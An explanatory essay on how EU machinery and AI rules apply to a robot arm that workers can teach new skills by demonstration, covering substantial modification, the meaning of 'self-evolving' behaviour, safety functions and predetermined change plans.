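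The integrator's risk assessment has to cover hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale and may arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the intended way. An integrator who sells an arm as teachable can foresee that a customer will one day teach it to carry something sharp, but not which way the arm will point the edge after five demonstrations. The duty therefore probably covers sharp parts in general but not the particular skill.

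The control system of a machine with self-evolving behaviour must also keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space". The movement space is easy to define, and a supervisor can easily enforce it. Whether a new skill falls within the task depends on how the integrator worded the task. The bracket lesson is within a task written as "hands over parts", but it takes the arm outside one written as "hands over plastic housings", which the control system should have prevented.

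The European Union's text also requires a machine's design to prevent changes to its "settings or rules" that could lead to a hazardous situation. This covers changes made by the machine or its operators, including while it is learning. A strict reader could argue that a learned skill is a rule that the machine has generated, so an arm has to refuse a lesson that would make it present a blade to someone, which it could do only if it could recognise blades. On a narrower reading, the provision protects only the limits of the safety functions, which it mentions in the same sentence. The worker could then teach the arm anything she liked but couldn't raise its energy limit. The strict reading has some support, because the requirement appears a second time without any mention of safety functions.

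Other requirements would help after something goes wrong. The machine must collect evidence of changes to its software, so an investigator could tell which lesson was active when the worker was cut. It must also record data on the decisions of software that performs safety functions, and users must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. If each skill is a separate module, a correction may only require deleting the bracket skill, but if a single network holds all the skills, the factory needs a copy of the weights from before the lesson.

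The rule on sharp edges may not cover a bracket in the gripper, because it applies to accessible parts of the machinery and the bracket is a workpiece. A more general rule, that products used or created during the machine's operation must not endanger health, seems to fit better.

The strictest procedure, in which an outside body has to take part in the assessment, applies to safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. It also applies to machines with a built-in system of this kind that performs safety functions, although only that system needs the outside assessment. The bracket skill appears to fall outside this procedure because its job is to deliver brackets. A vision model that recognises sharp parts and tightens the supervisor's limits would need the outside assessment. The law could therefore require an independent examination of the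 component that protects the worker from the blade, but let the integrator check the skill that moves the blade.

That division is reasonable as long as the other component actually provides the protection. But the regulation treats any function as a safety function if it serves a protective measure and could increase the risk if it failed. If the factory relies on the arm's learned skill of presenting the blunt end and has nothing else to prevent cuts, that skill is arguably performing a safety function.

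### Can five demonstrations make someone a manufacturer?

Under the European Union's regulation, any person or firm that makes a "substantial modification" to a machine in service takes on the duties of its manufacturer. They must assess the risks, declare on their sole responsibility that the machine complies, and go through the appropriate assessment procedure. The bracket lesson counts as a substantial modification only if it meets all the conditions in the regulation's definition.

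The lesson easily meets some of the conditions. A modification can be physical or digital, and the lesson is digital, at least if it changes stored software. It is less clear whether adding a video for an unchanged model to process also modifies the machine. The lesson also creates a new hazard, because it introduces a risk of cuts that the housings don't pose.

The change must also be one that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. The integrator planned for somebody to teach the arm, but if the instructions limit teaching to light, rounded parts, it would be hard to argue that the integrator had planned for the bracket.

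The last condition is the most technical. The new hazard must require either extra measures for stability or mechanical strength, which a light bracket doesn't, or an additional guard or protective device that makes it necessary to modify the existing safety controls. The outcome then depends on what it takes to make the handover safe:

| What the cut edge requires | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
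| Cut-resistant gloves and a warning | Probably not, since neither is a guard or protective device on the machine |
| A fixed cover over the edge that leaves the safety controls alone | Probably not |
| Lower energy limits in the existing supervisor | Probably not, because the factory adds no guard or device |
| A new sensor that triggers the protective stop when a hand nears the edge | Probably yes |

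These answers are interpretations of the text, and a court could disagree. Whether a change is a substantial modification depends on what the hazard requires, not on what the factory does. A factory that needs the new sensor but doesn't install it has still made a substantial modification, and has left its worker unprotected.

So five demonstrations could make someone a manufacturer. Read literally, the text defines the manufacturer as the natural or legal person who carries out the modification. The worker moved the arm, but as part of her job, so the new manufacturer is presumably her employer. The exemption for people who modify their own machines covers only non-professional users.

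The consequences may be milder than they sound. According to the recitals, whoever makes the modification needn't repeat tests on machines in the same assembly that the modification doesn't affect. The factory can also carry out the assessment itself, unless the arm belongs to one of the listed higher-risk categories.

More awkwardly, the definition is circular in practice. Somebody has to assess the risks of handing over brackets to find out whether the lesson requires a new protective device, and that assessment is most of the work the factory hoped to avoid. The test is workable for a firm that rebuilds a press every few years, but much less so for a worker who has just spent ten minutes guiding a robot arm and has no reason to think she has modified a machine.

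A lesson can also create a serious hazard without being a substantial modification, for instance when gloves are the right protection against it. Nobody then becomes the manufacturer, and the original declaration stays in place even though the arm now does something else. This gap may be covered by national rules on protecting workers while they use machinery, which the regulation allows member states to have.

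The European Commission's guide to the regulation may eventually clarify matters, though it won't be legally binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group endorsed the first four chapters of the Commission guide on 5 November 2026. One of these chapters covers the reliability of control systems, but it is mainly about cybersecurity. None covers substantial modification, and the editors have not fully agreed on the drafts about AI in safety functions.

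### Is a frozen model "self-evolving"?

The regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. Suppose the bench has a camera system that detects hands with a neural network, and the maker trained the network in a laboratory and fixed its weights before sale. If the network counts as self-evolving, an outside body has to assess the system. If not, the system is probably an ordinary device for detecting people, which is in a less strict category. The maker can then assess it alone if the maker follows European standards covering all the relevant requirements.

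Intertek (2025) argues for the broad reading, on the grounds that a system's unpredictability comes from its behaviour having been learned, and it makes little difference whether the learning has stopped. This reading would cover frozen networks, networks adapted from larger models and policies from reinforcement learning. Intertek sells assessments of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in the broad reading, although that doesn't make the argument wrong. A frozen network can still fail badly in new surroundings, as the ice-pouring robot did once a second red object was on the table.

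On a narrow reading, only a system that keeps learning in service is "self-evolving". The wording of the European Union's regulation seems to favour this reading. It requires the risk assessment to consider how the machine's behaviour will evolve over its life after it is sold, and a network with fixed weights and fixed inputs doesn't evolve after sale. If lawmakers had meant every trained network, they could have written "machine learning" and left out "self-evolving". But the narrow reading would let a maker avoid outside assessment of a large, poorly understood network by freezing it.

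A model that learns from a video falls between the two readings. Its weights are fixed, like the hand detector's, but the worker can teach it a new skill in half a minute. The regulation refers to self-evolving *behaviour* and doesn't mention weights, so such a model could count even on the narrow reading. One could reply that its behaviour didn't evolve by itself, because the worker changed it. The dispute affects the bench only if the model performs a safety function. If it does, the reading based on behaviour makes more sense, because the worker's safety depends on what the arm does with the bracket, regardless of where the software stores the lesson.

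### Changes approved in advance

An assessor could also approve a range of future lessons before the first one takes place. The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn in service. A change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, at the first conformity assessment, and described it in the technical documentation.

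That rule no longer applies directly to machinery. To avoid overlap between the AI Act and the machinery rules, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to the part of the Act's annex where only a few of its articles apply. In exchange, the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its articles on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The article that contains the rule on changes determined in advance is not among those listed.

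This may matter less than it seems, because the machinery rules have their own, vaguer version. A change the manufacturer has foreseen or planned can't be a substantial modification, and the risk assessment has to cover the developments the manufacturer foresees. An integrator could use this to plan for sharp parts from the beginning. But the machinery rules don't specify how precise the plan has to be. An assessor could learn nothing about brackets from a plan that said only "The customer may teach new tasks."

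It is also uncertain whether the new requirements will apply to the bracket skill. The European Union's 2026 amendment defines a safety component as one that is intended to prevent or reduce risks, or whose failure endangers people. A skill that hands over blades could fit the second part. To be high-risk, however, the AI must also be part of a product that requires third-party assessment, and the arm may not require it. The Commission's new rules could therefore cover the hand detector but not the skill.

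American medical regulation shows more clearly what a precise plan looks like. The maker of a device that uses AI can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. Any other change goes through the usual process.

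A plan for the bench could follow this structure. It might allow the robot to learn to handle rigid parts under 500 grams with marked sharp edges, if people teach it by hand-guiding from at least two sides of the bench. It would require the supervisor to use edge limits for every part. The test protocol could specify 300 handovers of a blunt dummy to several people, with staged violations to confirm that the camera check works. It would also state which result would require more teaching and how to restore the previous version of the skill. The plan would not cover hot or flexible parts, and the factory would have to call the assessor for those.

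The comparison is weakest on who makes the change. A device maker usually has engineers to prepare an update, stored patient data to test it on, and some time before release. At the bench, the worker makes the change during her shift, and the people who will receive the brackets are already there. The arm would have to enforce the plan itself, for example by running a new skill only with the dummy until the tests are complete and a second person has looked at the real bracket and released the skill.
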